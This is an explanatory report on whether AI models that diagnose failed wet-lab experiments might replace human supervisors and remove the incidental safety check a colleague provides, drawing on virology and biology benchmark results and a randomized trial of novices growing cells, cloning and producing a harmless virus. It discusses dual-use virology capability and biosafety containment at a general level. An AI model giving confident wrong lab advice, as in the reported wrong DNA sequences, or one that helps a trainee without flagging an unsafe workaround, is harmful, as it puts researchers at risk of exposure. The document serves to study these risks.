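# AI troubleshooting of failed experiments in place of expert supervisors

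## What is the argument about trainees, failed experiments and AI?

Troubleshooting in a laboratory means working out why an experiment failed and what to change before repeating it. Biologists have mostly learned it from one another. AI models have also become good at it. Leading models outscore most specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions about what went wrong in virology experiments and what to do next. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, built the test with practising virologists.

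One worry is that using AI to troubleshoot failed experiments could lead to accidents in legitimate research. A trainee (a student, new technician or early postdoc still learning the techniques) who got stuck used to have to ask somebody for help. Explaining the problem also revealed how the trainee was working and what they planned to try next, and sometimes the other person noticed that the plan was dangerous. If the trainee asks a model instead, no colleague hears the plan.

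### Why experiments fail, and whom a trainee asks

Failure is routine in wet labs, where people handle cells, microbes or chemicals. In *The Cycle of Doubt*, Woo and Walsh (2025) observed scientists at work and described producing data as "riddled with potential failures", from preparing samples to operating instruments. The scientists tended to blame themselves before looking for outside causes.

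Very different causes can produce the same failed result. Cell cultures, for example, can be contaminated by bacteria, fungi or other unwanted material. Biocompare's *How to Prevent Cell Culture Contamination* lists possible sources including people, the air in the room, the incubator, the safety cabinet, the water and the reagents. Imperial College London ranks poor sterile technique as the most common cause and notes that some contaminants are hard to detect. A trainee with spoiled cultures therefore has many possible causes to consider, and their own technique is among the most likely.

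Manuals help only so far, because much of the skill is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and watching and seldom write down. Collins (2001), a sociologist who did fieldwork among physicists measuring sapphire, attributed part of a long delay in their research to missing tacit knowledge and stressed the importance of personal contact between experimenters.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, written by a virologist, gives a good first-hand description of how trainees in the field get help. During the author's PhD, students with a bench problem often went to several "senior colleagues", who had anywhere from two to twenty years of experience with the technique. Some of these colleagues were still PhD students themselves. The students showed them pictures of their cells or gels, shared sections of the lab notebook and described the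 next steps they were considering. Nobody went to the principal investigator, the scientist who heads the group and answers for its work, with a question that two minutes of Googling would settle.

The trainee's planned next step is the item to pay attention to, because a colleague can see the fault from a picture of dying cells but needs the plan to see what the trainee is about to do about it.

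### Biosafety levels and the cabinet

Laboratories do not rely on chance conversations for their safety. They work under one of four biosafety levels (BSL), which set the precautions for a given piece of work. ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, from the preparedness agency of the US health department, describes them roughly like this:

- BSL-1 covers agents that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults. Standard good practice is enough, with no special equipment.
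- BSL-2 covers agents of moderate risk, which can do harm if someone inhales or swallows them or gets them on the skin.
- BSL-3 covers agents that may travel through the air and cause lethal infection. Researchers do every experiment inside a safety cabinet or a sealed enclosure.
- BSL-4 covers agents that pose a high risk of airborne infection and of life-threatening disease for which no vaccine or therapy exists. Staff work in air-supplied suits or through fully enclosed cabinets.

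According to Lab Manager, a trade magazine, a biosafety level is the conclusion of a risk assessment, and the same organism can require different levels depending on the procedure, volume and concentration. A trainee who changes the procedure to rescue an experiment can therefore go beyond what the assessment covered, even with the same organism.

The formal system also requires supervision. Even at BSL-1, according to Boston University's *Biosafety Levels*, a scientist trained in microbiology or a related field must supervise the staff. But that rule does not ensure that anyone is with the trainee when the cultures turn cloudy again at eight in the evening.

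*Primary Containment for Biohazards*, an appendix to the US government's biosafety handbook, explains how the common type of biological safety cabinet (Class II) works. A fan draws room air into a grille along the front edge, away from the worker. Filtered air flows down over the work surface, and a second filter cleans the exhaust. This protects the worker, the culture and the surroundings. A horizontal clean bench blows filtered air from the back, across the work and out toward the user, so it protects only the culture. Early clean-air cubicles had the same flaw and were unsuitable for infectious agents because the worker sat in the contaminated airstream.

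### One contaminated culture, two conversations

In a hypothetical case, a trainee is growing a line of human cells. Nobody has added a virus, and as far as anyone knows the cells carry nothing harmful. They still belong in a biosafety cabinet because nobody can be sure of that. Iowa State University's *Biosafety Manual* allows BSL-1 handling only for well-established cell lines that do not come from humans or other primates and are confirmed to be free of primate pathogens.

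A trainee's cultures turn cloudy for the third time in a month. The trainee has already replaced the reagents and cleaned the incubator, and now suspects the cabinet, which several groups share. The next room has a clean bench that hardly anyone uses. It blows filtered air outward, which should keep dust out. The trainee decides to do the next batch there.

Using a clean bench is a fairly sensible way to keep cells clean and might work, but it would blow whatever is in the cultures into the trainee's face. The handbook's appendix rules out clean benches for all cell culture. If the next batch comes out clear, the trainee won't be able to tell from the result that anything was wrong. Using the bench is an unsafe workaround, meaning a change that a trainee improvises to rescue an experiment and that weakens protection against exposure or release.

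In the first scenario, the trainee shows an older student the photographs and notebook and mentions the plan to move to the clean bench. The older student replies that the clean bench blows air at the user and is not for cells, then walks over to the cabinet and finds the trainee's notes lying across the front grille. A blocked grille lets room air flow straight onto the work, which would explain the cloudy cultures. The trainee gets the technical answer they wanted, along with a safety review nobody requested, referred to here as the incidental check.

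Now suppose the trainee uploads the same photographs to a model, describes the cultures and asks what is causing the contamination. The model lists likely causes, with disturbed airflow in the cabinet near the top. This may be a better diagnosis than the older student would have made from the pictures. The clean bench never comes up, because the trainee asked about the cause and thinks of the bench as just another place to sit. They take "disturbed airflow" as confirmation and move next door.

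Both stories could go the other way, so the argument depends on how often each outcome happens. The older student might be busy, glance at the picture and suggest fresh reagents, or might use the clean bench for cells too. The trainee might type out the whole plan, and the model's reply might open with a warning.

### Four premises and a conclusion

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows, with the evidence that each step would need.

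1. AI models diagnose failed experiments as well as experts do. To show this, someone has to put the same problems to both, and the problems should come from real laboratories and resist a web search. A trial at the bench has to follow, since a correct diagnosis is of little use to a person who cannot act on it.
2. Trainees will therefore ask models instead of people. No test score can establish that. It takes surveys or records of whom trainees consult before and after they get access to a model, and these have to separate trainees who drop the colleague from trainees who ask the model first and the colleague anyway.
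3. Asking a person for technical help also exposes unsafe workarounds. Observers could sit in on such conversations, or incident reports could record how a near miss came to light. This is awkward to study, because a colleague who talks a trainee out of a bad idea leaves behind no accident and usually no paperwork.
4. A model does not expose them as well. The natural test is a technical question with a hazard buried in it that the asker does not point out, put both to models and to experienced people. Researchers would also need to know how much of their plans trainees type in, since a model cannot flag a step that the trainee leaves out.

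The conclusion is that accidents become more likely.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion could fail if trainees think up fewer workarounds than before. Suppose, for illustration, that trainees in a department think up 100 unsafe workarounds a year and always ask a colleague about them. Colleagues catch 40, and 60 go ahead. If half the questions move to a model that catches one in ten, colleagues catch 20, the model catches 5, and 75 go ahead. But trainees improvise because they are stuck, so quicker and better diagnoses might reduce the number of workarounds. If it fell from 100 to 80, 60 would go ahead, the same number as before the model was introduced. The conclusion therefore depends on how many fewer workarounds models catch than colleagues do, and on how many workarounds good advice makes unnecessary.

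### Who has made the argument

Nobody appears to have published it whole. The parts exist separately, and their writers mostly had something else in mind.

SecureBio's essay comes closest to making the first half of the argument. It points out that a first-year student can now describe a failed experiment, show an image and get guidance "comparable to consulting a senior colleague". SecureBio treats this as a gain for research and a danger if used by people who mean harm, but does not discuss accidents. The essay also gives a reason to doubt that the switch to AI had begun. SecureBio asked some of the test's participants whether they used language models in their work, and all of them said no, though nearly all expected large gains from a model that good. However, these participants were trained virologists, and they answered when OpenAI's o3 was the leading model.

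*Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of scientists who do physical experiments, also found reluctance to rely on AI. One participant feared that a single wrong answer could waste ten hours of surgery and the months he had spent training a rat, and another preferred human judgment because of the gravity of the data. However, Seth Donoughe of SecureBio remarked in TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that virtually anyone now has access to a "non-judgmental" virology expert. He was thinking of would-be weapon makers, but an adviser who does not judge must also appeal to a trainee who suspects, as Woo and Walsh's scientists did at first, that the failure is their own fault.

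*A Design Science Blueprint for an Orchestrated AI Assistant in Doctoral Supervision* (2025) lists reduced dialogue and tacit mentoring between students and supervisors among the risks of such an assistant. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) recommends that early-career researchers do the skill-building parts of research without AI until they can manage them alone. Both papers are concerned with what students learn, which is a separate question from whether they get hurt.

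Wylie, in *Socialization through stories of disaster in engineering laboratories*, found that undergraduates pick up many of a group's norms informally, in everyday talk. *Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists, asked how much harm could come from their own laboratory if they were careless, and 71 of 91 answers were "no harm at all" or "a small amount". People who think that way will seldom ask specifically for safety advice, so a safety check might have to happen when they ask a technical question.

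The source closest to the part of the argument about accidents is a University of Virginia blog post, *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026). It describes a Los Alamos National Laboratory experiment in which, during early development, a model kept telling beginners to press a red button that the equipment did not have. The post argues that confidently wrong advice can waste hours and "increase the chance of unsafe improvisation". *LabSafety Bench* (2024), a test of models' knowledge of laboratory hazards, raises a similar concern about people trusting models' errors. Both sources concern harm from bad advice, whereas in the contamination example the advice was right and the harm came from a conversation that did not take place. More accurate models would fix the first problem but might worsen the second. Some people in biosafety expect models to help catch hazards. *AI‑Enabled Lab Safety* (2026),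 a workshop from ABSA International, the biosafety profession's association, presents chatbots as practical tools for hazard analysis and risk assessment.

### Accident as against misuse

Most public discussion of AI and virology is about deliberate harm. The field has separate words for deliberate and accidental harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) uses "biosecurity" mainly for preventing the deliberate or unauthorized creation, acquisition or release of harmful agents, and "biosafety" for accidental exposure, release or harm arising from legitimate research.

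The misuse argument also starts from AI's ability to troubleshoot experiments. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) predicted that AI assistants would help less experienced researchers troubleshoot, and that they would help malicious researchers too. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) drew on the VCT to argue that scarce expertise has kept the number of capable attackers small, and that models now provide that expertise. It recommends default filters on what models will explain, and a vetting process through which legitimate researchers can have the filters removed.

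That remedy would not help the trainee at the clean bench, a legitimate researcher who would pass the vetting. SecureBio's own proposal is that public models withhold expert guidance on the methods most conducive to mass harm, such as detailed culturing protocols for BSL-3 and BSL-4 organisms. This would not affect a question about cloudy cell cultures. In the accident argument, too, some friction is useful, namely the small nuisance of having to go and find someone, but here everybody wants the person who faces it to succeed.

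A few sources discuss accidents and misuse together. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) describes both a graduate student who asks a chatbot how to run a complex experiment and a malicious actor, and warns that the result could be dangerous in either case. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) mentions in passing that people might deploy AI in biology in ways that raise the risk of both accidents and misuse. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of automated research, gives a biological reason to take accidents seriously in their own right. Small quantities limit the scale of most incidents in chemistry, but organisms replicate, so a small release may grow.

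## How well do AI models diagnose failed experiments compared with experts?

On most published tests, AI models now diagnose failed experiments better than individual experts do. The main exceptions are two OpenAI tests from 2025 that required written answers instead of multiple choice. Nearly all of these comparisons use one expert working alone, whereas a stuck trainee can usually ask several people.

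### How SecureBio built the VCT

The VCT began as more than 500 questions that 68 virologists drew from their own lab work. SecureBio recruited many of them at a virology society's annual meeting. Each virologist had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was just under six years.

Other experts reviewed and edited every question, with names hidden on both sides. People without the expertise then tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

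The web-search step makes it unlikely that a model scores well just by finding a page with the answer. The answer could still be scattered across the model's training data, and SecureBio thinks this is roughly what happens. It says models have pieced together practical knowledge from papers, online forums and patents, which is something like having talked to hundreds of specialists. A trainee would benefit just as much from answers pieced together this way.

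The test covers a narrower range of biology than a trainee's work does. SecureBio chose virology methods that could be used for good or harm, plus closely related ones. It left out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. A routine problem like the cloudy cultures in the earlier example is at best on the edge of this range.

In the version that produced the published expert scores, each question has 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must select all the correct ones, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). An invented example might describe three cloudy batches of cells, mention that fresh reagents and a clean incubator made no difference, and include a photograph of the safety cabinet. The statements might include "the notes lying on the front grille could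 be the cause" (true) and "the exhaust filter protects the cultures" (false). Someone who judges five of six statements correctly gets no credit for the question.

### VCT scores from 2025 to 2026

SecureBio gave each expert only questions in the specialities they had named, but the experts still averaged just 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the original 2025 comparison, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered. There were about three dozen experts, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a press account from spring 2026, so o3 beat all but about two of them.

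Other models also outscored most experts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, better than 81% of the experts, and a late-2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, better than 75%. The first model to pass the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024. It predates "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so a model did not need to be a reasoning model to outscore the median expert.

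Experts trailed the best model even on questions without images, so the images don't explain their lower scores either. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology tests, ten times each, using only the text questions from the VCT. Over that period, the best score on the VCT questions more than quadrupled, and o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. Telling a model to reason step by step made little difference, although models with built-in extended reasoning typically did better.

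By April 2026, the best models had outscored every individual expert in the comparison. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, the highest result SecureBio had measured on the full test. OpenAI had switched off its filter for biological content during the test, so the score reflects the model's knowledge and may overstate the help a member of the public can get from it.

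Hindustan Times reports higher scores, from 55% to 61% for the latest models, and puts them level with teams of the top human virologists. This range is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's 52.0%, which was supposedly a record only weeks earlier. Newer models might explain some of the difference. Some of the higher scores might also come from the text questions alone, since LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test*, a page that collects model scores, lists a result of about 60% and describes the VCT as a text benchmark. The Hindustan Times article doesn't explain how the virologists' teams worked or were scored, which is unfortunate because a team represents a laboratory much better than one person does.

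Comparisons over time are also getting harder because the test has changed. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a revised version with 279 questions, 107 of them text only. Experts score 21.1% on the text questions, so the revision has not raised their score much. A chart that combines scores from both versions should still say so. The best models in spring 2026 still clearly outscored specialists, answering roughly half to three-fifths of the questions correctly, compared with about a fifth for a specialist.

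SecureBio has built similar tests for other kinds of work. Its Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers techniques that any molecular biology lab uses, so it is more relevant to the average trainee than the VCT. Experts scored 32.5% on it in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, while GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% in SecureBio's. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers viruses that a panel considered especially open to misuse, experts scored 31.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% in the same two comparisons.

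Some models refuse many of these questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the molecular biology test and over 90% of the pathogen test, and GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the pathogen test. GPT-5.5, with the filter off, refused almost none. Refusals are meant to stop misuse, but they may also keep trainees from relying on AI alone, because a trainee who gets one may have to ask a colleague (or may just try another model). Judging by these two tests, trainees would be refused most often on questions about dangerous pathogens, where an accident would also be worst.

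### The UK government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has its own private set of open-ended troubleshooting questions, which simulate common problems in experiments. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry questions.

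A model first beat the experts in mid-2024. By the time of the report, every frontier model AISI tested could do so, and the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts in relative terms. With the biology baseline of 44%, that is a little over 80% of the available marks.

AI models grade the answers in this test, which is a real weakness, and AISI says checking their reliability is a significant focus of its current work. An AI grader might be too generous to a fluent, thorough answer that misses the fault, and models usually write fluent, thorough answers. However, the bias would have to be large to produce a gap of nearly 40 points.

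AISI also ran a test with photographs, which resembles a trainee's situation at the bench more closely than any other test. AISI based the questions on problems a novice would meet when trying to follow a protocol, such as identifying colonies in a petri dish, dealing with contamination or reading an instrument correctly, and worded them the way a novice would ask for advice. The experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three tasks.

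For a long time, AI models were poor at diagnosing failed experiments. AISI describes their earlier answers as far below the advice available from a PhD student in a relevant lab, who is the person a trainee would actually ask. Models first outperformed the experts in mid-2025, more than a year after Gemini 1.5 Pro passed the median virologist on the VCT. This delay suggests that a model could be very good at expert questions and still be a poor substitute for the PhD student. By late 2025, the quality of the models' advice was no longer a good reason to expect trainees to keep asking people.

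### Where experts stayed ahead

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports several troubleshooting tests and compares the two models with o3 and models from other developers. The results vary a lot from test to test.

| Test | Format | Human baseline | Result for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
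| SecureBio virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | Multiple choice, with images | Average 40% | All above |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 80th-percentile expert 63%, consensus of experts 80% | All above 63%, none above 80% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended, 108 questions | Short written answer | Median expert 42%, consensus of experts 54% | All below 42% |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | Short written answer | 80th-percentile expert 36.4% | All below |

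ProtocolQA was originally a multiple-choice test from FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for science. FutureHouse introduced serious errors into commonly published protocols and described the resulting lab outcomes, and test-takers had to choose how to fix the procedure. OpenAI removed the answer options to make the test harder and more realistic, and used 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of wet-lab experience as the baseline. The models scored below the median scientist, even though the original protocols had already been published.

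For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists to write down protocols they had used themselves that were not available online. The scientists then added subtle or realistic mistakes in carrying out the protocols and described the failed result. The test has three such questions for each of 52 protocols. Twelve other experts took it, and OpenAI set its threshold at their 80th-percentile score, so a model could miss the threshold and still do better than a typical expert.

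Models did well when they had options to choose from and badly when they had to come up with the diagnosis themselves, except on AISI's open-ended questions, where they easily outperformed the experts. The question format therefore can't fully explain the results. The tests also differ in how obscure the faults are, who the experts were and how strictly the graders marked. Written-answer tests are more realistic in one respect, because a trainee with a failed experiment has no list of options.

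Progress on ProtocolQA since August 2025 is less clear. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex reportedly scored 43.8% in 2026, which would put it just above the median expert but still ten points below the consensus. That figure may be a copying error, because it is identical to o3's score on the VCT. If it is correct, models have improved much more slowly on ProtocolQA than on SecureBio's tests, and the claim that they match experts holds better for some kinds of troubleshooting than for others.

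### Why one virology baseline is 40% and the other 22.1%

OpenAI's virology questions come from SecureBio and test much the same skill as the VCT, but their human baseline is nearly twice as high as the VCT's. OpenAI doesn't explain why. The most likely reason is that the two tests are scored differently. OpenAI labels its set as multiple choice, which normally means picking one answer, whereas the VCT experts had to find every correct statement.

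Guessing raises scores far more when each question has a single right answer. Suppose that an expert knows the answer to 22.1% of the questions and guesses on the rest. With five options and one right answer, a fifth of the guesses succeed, for a total score of about 38%. If the expert instead has to mark five statements as true or false, a blind guess gets the whole set right only once in 32 tries. The number of options is an assumption, but the example shows that a change of format alone could account for almost the entire gap.

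The question sets may also differ, since OpenAI's has 350 questions and the published VCT has 322. OpenAI also says it replaced an out-of-date virology evaluation with the latest version on the recommendation of outside reviewers. The gap between the two expert baselines could therefore have several causes, and it isn't good evidence that OpenAI found better virologists. A model's score on one set isn't comparable with the experts' score on the other.

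### Why the experts score so low

Experts answered fewer than a quarter of the VCT questions in their own field correctly. They had internet access, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI in the sciences. Part of the reason for the low score is the strict marking, which gives credit only when every statement in a question is judged correctly. If a question has ten statements and an expert has an independent 86% chance of judging each one correctly, the expert gets the whole question right 22% of the time. At 92% per statement, that rises to 43%. Real questions are messier than this, but an AI model could double the experts' score with a fairly small advantage on each statement.

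The experts also worked under conditions unusual for a laboratory. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which they had never seen before, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues, according to Zhang et al. Barring colleagues makes sense if the aim is to measure what one expert knows, but it removes the help that virologists normally turn to when they are stuck.

SecureBio describes each answer in the test's key as the consensus of a few virologists on the right way to solve the problem, so the test measures how well one person, working alone, can predict what several others agreed on. SecureBio was surprised at how poorly individual experts did and how well the models did. It attributes the models' success to "the wisdom of the crowd", since their training data contains the views of so many specialists.

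An answer key of this kind can also be wrong, or right only in some labs. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer, and began to wonder how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard. Justen found that scores on some other biology tests levelled off well short of 100%, and suspects that the tests contain errors. Such flaws matter little when comparing scores of 22% and 44%, but they will matter more if models' scores approach 100%.

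In OpenAI's results, experts scored higher as a group than individually. On ProtocolQA, the median expert scored 42% and the consensus of experts 54%. On the tacit-knowledge questions, the consensus scored 80% and an expert who had done better than most scored 63%. As of August 2025, the models scored between the two. If Hindustan Times is right about the teams of virologists, models had caught up with groups on the VCT by spring 2026.

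None of these baselines quite matches the people a trainee would ask. An older student with two years of experience probably knows less than the virologists who took the VCT. But a trainee can ask three such students in an afternoon, and at least one of them may have seen the same failure on the same equipment. It is hard to say which effect is bigger, and nobody seems to have compared a model with an ordinary research group on the same failed experiments.

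The exact margin may not matter much for the argument about accidents, which only requires that a trainee find the model worth asking and quicker to reach than a colleague. The scores make that plausible for a wide range of problems, including questions about photographs, which models used to answer poorly. The scores are weaker evidence that a trainee no longer needs a colleague's technical advice.

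### What the tests leave out

In a 2025 talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio researcher Cai explains that a VCT question gives the model a scenario with all the information it needs. The model then has to say which factors to change and which are irrelevant. Cai calls the test "pretty limited" because it covers only a single exchange, with no follow-up questions.

Gathering the relevant information is a large part of troubleshooting at the bench. A virologist who writes a test question already knows what went wrong and includes the relevant facts. The trainee with the cloudy cultures doesn't know that the notes on the cabinet's front grille matter, so they may photograph the flask and never mention the cabinet. An older student might ask about the cabinet or go and look at it. A model might ask too, but a test with one question and one answer gives no credit for asking.

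Expert wording also helps, because someone who can describe a failure in the right terms has already done part of the diagnosis. SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise, but argues that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can get a beginner to that point. AISI's photograph questions avoid the problem of expert wording but not that of missing facts, because AISI still chose the photograph. Users also may not get everything a model can offer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices who worked with models scored 27.7% on the VCT, above the experts but well below o3 alone.

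The tests also aren't designed to find out whether a model notices danger. By the published descriptions, they give marks for the correct technical answer:

- On the VCT, a model gets the mark for choosing the right set of statements. SecureBio says that the questions test knowledge essential for competent and successful lab work, and that the test does not measure hazardousness as such.
- On ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the task is to find an error and correct it. The description of the experiment explains how the result failed, and OpenAI doesn't mention any marks for pointing out that a step could expose someone.
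- On its own questions, AISI measures how helpful the advice is. It keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse, so some of its marking schemes might include safety points, but it doesn't report a score for them.

Even if an individual VCT statement were about containment, a virologist would already have thought of the danger and written it down. Judging whether that statement is correct is easier than spotting a hazard that nobody has pointed out, as the older student did on hearing about the clean bench. A model that gives the right diagnosis and adds a warning gets the same mark as one that gives only the diagnosis. There are tests of whether models recognise laboratory hazards, but they are separate from the ones on which models have beaten the virologists.

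SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 includes a safety test called BioTIER, which focuses on catastrophic misuse and checks whether a model can tell harmful requests from ordinary biology. Experts sorted its 542 prompts into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. A question about cloudy cell cultures would presumably be among the prompts to answer, so a model would pass by being willing to help, regardless of what the trainee planned to do next.

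## Does the advice work for a novice at the bench?

In the largest trial so far, AI models from mid-2025 helped beginners get somewhat further with laboratory work, but did not make them more likely to finish it. The benefit was clearest in growing human cells, a skill people usually learn from a mentor. A later review of the participants' notebooks suggests that many failures came from choosing the wrong materials, often on a model's advice, and that newer models no longer make some of those mistakes. However, these studies mostly compare models with the internet, and the argument about trainees requires comparing them with a supervisor.

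### How Active Site ran its trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that Active Site, a research non-profit, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models, and then participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 participants had only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions.

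The trial had five tasks: accurate pipetting, growing human cells, molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA into a ring called a plasmid), producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The main outcome was how many people completed the "core sequence" of cell culture, cloning and virus production.

Active Site told participants what to achieve but not how. They had to find a method, work out which equipment they needed and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Active Site trained them only in safety and the use of AI models. It also blocked email, messaging and chatrooms, and participants could read online forums but not post. Neither group could ask anyone for technical help, so both were more isolated than any real trainee.

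Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports, however, that trained safety officers oversaw the participants continuously. The trial therefore removed technical help but kept someone in the room to notice danger. The accident argument is about roughly the opposite situation, a trainee with plenty of technical help and nobody watching. None of Active Site's preregistered outcomes measured safety, so the trial can't show whether novices who rely on models work more dangerously.

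### How far the novices got

Hardly anyone finished the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The rounded success rates for each task were:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
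| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

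Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an unplanned statistical analysis. They estimated that a novice with models was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without them, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit but doesn't rule out no benefit.

People with models also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the model group than of the other group completed the step. (Active Site's summary gives the figure as 16 of 17, so the steps were presumably counted differently.) The 21 results are related, because the same people move from one step to the next and an early lead tends to carry over. More people in the model group also started each task, so part of the benefit may have been helping people past their initial confusion.

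Forecasters had expected much higher success rates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey of 77 people before the results came out. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish the core sequence. The 17 virologists, the closest match in the survey to a trainee's senior colleagues, were the furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. They greatly overestimated what beginners can do with nobody to ask. But their figures imply that models raise success by about a third, which is close to the pooled estimate, while the figures for the whole survey imply that models more than double it. The groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain.

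### Growing cells without a mentor

Cell culture is the task that matters most for the argument about trainees. The trainee with the cloudy cultures was doing it, and it depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as sterile technique and recognizing healthy cells. Participants had to revive frozen human cells and keep them growing through three rounds, with most of the cells alive each time.

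In the model group, 68.8% managed it, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about 6% of the time (P = 0.059), just above the usual 5% cut-off. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that difference met the cut-off.

The second comparison needs some caution because it leaves out people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues also didn't correct for testing several tasks at once, which raises the chance that one of them looks significant by luck. Still, models probably did help with cell culture. Both groups kept 64 people, and the model group also did better on the other measures, succeeding about six days sooner on average and typically needing three attempts instead of four.

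The internet group's result may be just as important. More than half of these beginners learned to grow human cells in eight weeks without a model or a mentor. Hong and colleagues say this success rate was much higher than they anticipated and challenges the assumption that people need direct mentorship for this kind of work. Their surprise is a little odd, because the simulations they used to plan the trial assumed that 53% of the internet group would succeed. Still, many people can learn to grow cells without a colleague's help, and some of them could do so before AI models existed.

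But success in this task meant having enough living cells. Participants could achieve that with habits that protected the cells but not themselves, as the trainee at the clean bench might have done. The trial shows that novices can learn to make cell culture work on their own, but it doesn't show that they learn to do it safely.

Both groups most often named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This comparison is slightly unfair to AI because it sets YouTube against each model separately. Still, between the second and eighth weeks, the model group grew less convinced that models were helping them, while the internet group grew more convinced that models would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach sterile technique and the visual assessment of cells better than text does. A senior colleague can give a demonstration too and, unlike a video, can then watch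 the trainee try it and correct their technique.

### What the lab notebooks showed

Cloning was the only individual task on which the model group did worse. It also involved the most computer work, because participants first had to choose which pieces of DNA from a supplied collection would fit together and which method to use to join them. If models were as good as their test scores suggest, they should have helped most with this task.

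In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the model group's chat transcripts and lab notebooks to find out what went wrong. The reanalysis was a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation.

In the original coding, 60 of the 77 people in the model group requested materials for the cloning task, and 56 of those requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 produced the correct plasmids. The other 44 appeared to have chosen correctly and then failed at the bench, and the natural explanation was that they lacked the hand skills.

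That coding was too generous because it counted a choice as correct even when the right pieces of DNA were only some of those requested, as they were for many participants. Rodriguez and colleagues instead checked what each person had used in their last attempt. Of the 60 participants, 27 had used a wrong combination of pieces, and another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Their success rate was 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original coding.

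Counted this way, 31 people chose the wrong pieces or the wrong method, and 17 got both right but still failed. The 41% may still overstate the novices' hand skills, since people who planned correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that we can't know whether the 31 who planned incorrectly would also have failed at the bench. But the trial no longer supports the claim that missing hand skills were the main obstacle to cloning, because bad planning was at least as common an obstacle.

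Model errors caused much of the bad planning. Hong and colleagues found that models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The model group submitted its first requests sooner than the internet group but got them right at about the same rate. A novice who doesn't know what a correct answer looks like is unlikely to catch errors that an experienced colleague might spot at a glance.

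The recount doesn't show that the models made people fail. It covers only the model group, and many people in the internet group probably also chose wrongly without a model's advice, since the two groups' success rates were nearly the same (16% and 18%). The bad advice is a better explanation of why the models didn't help with cloning than of any harm they did.

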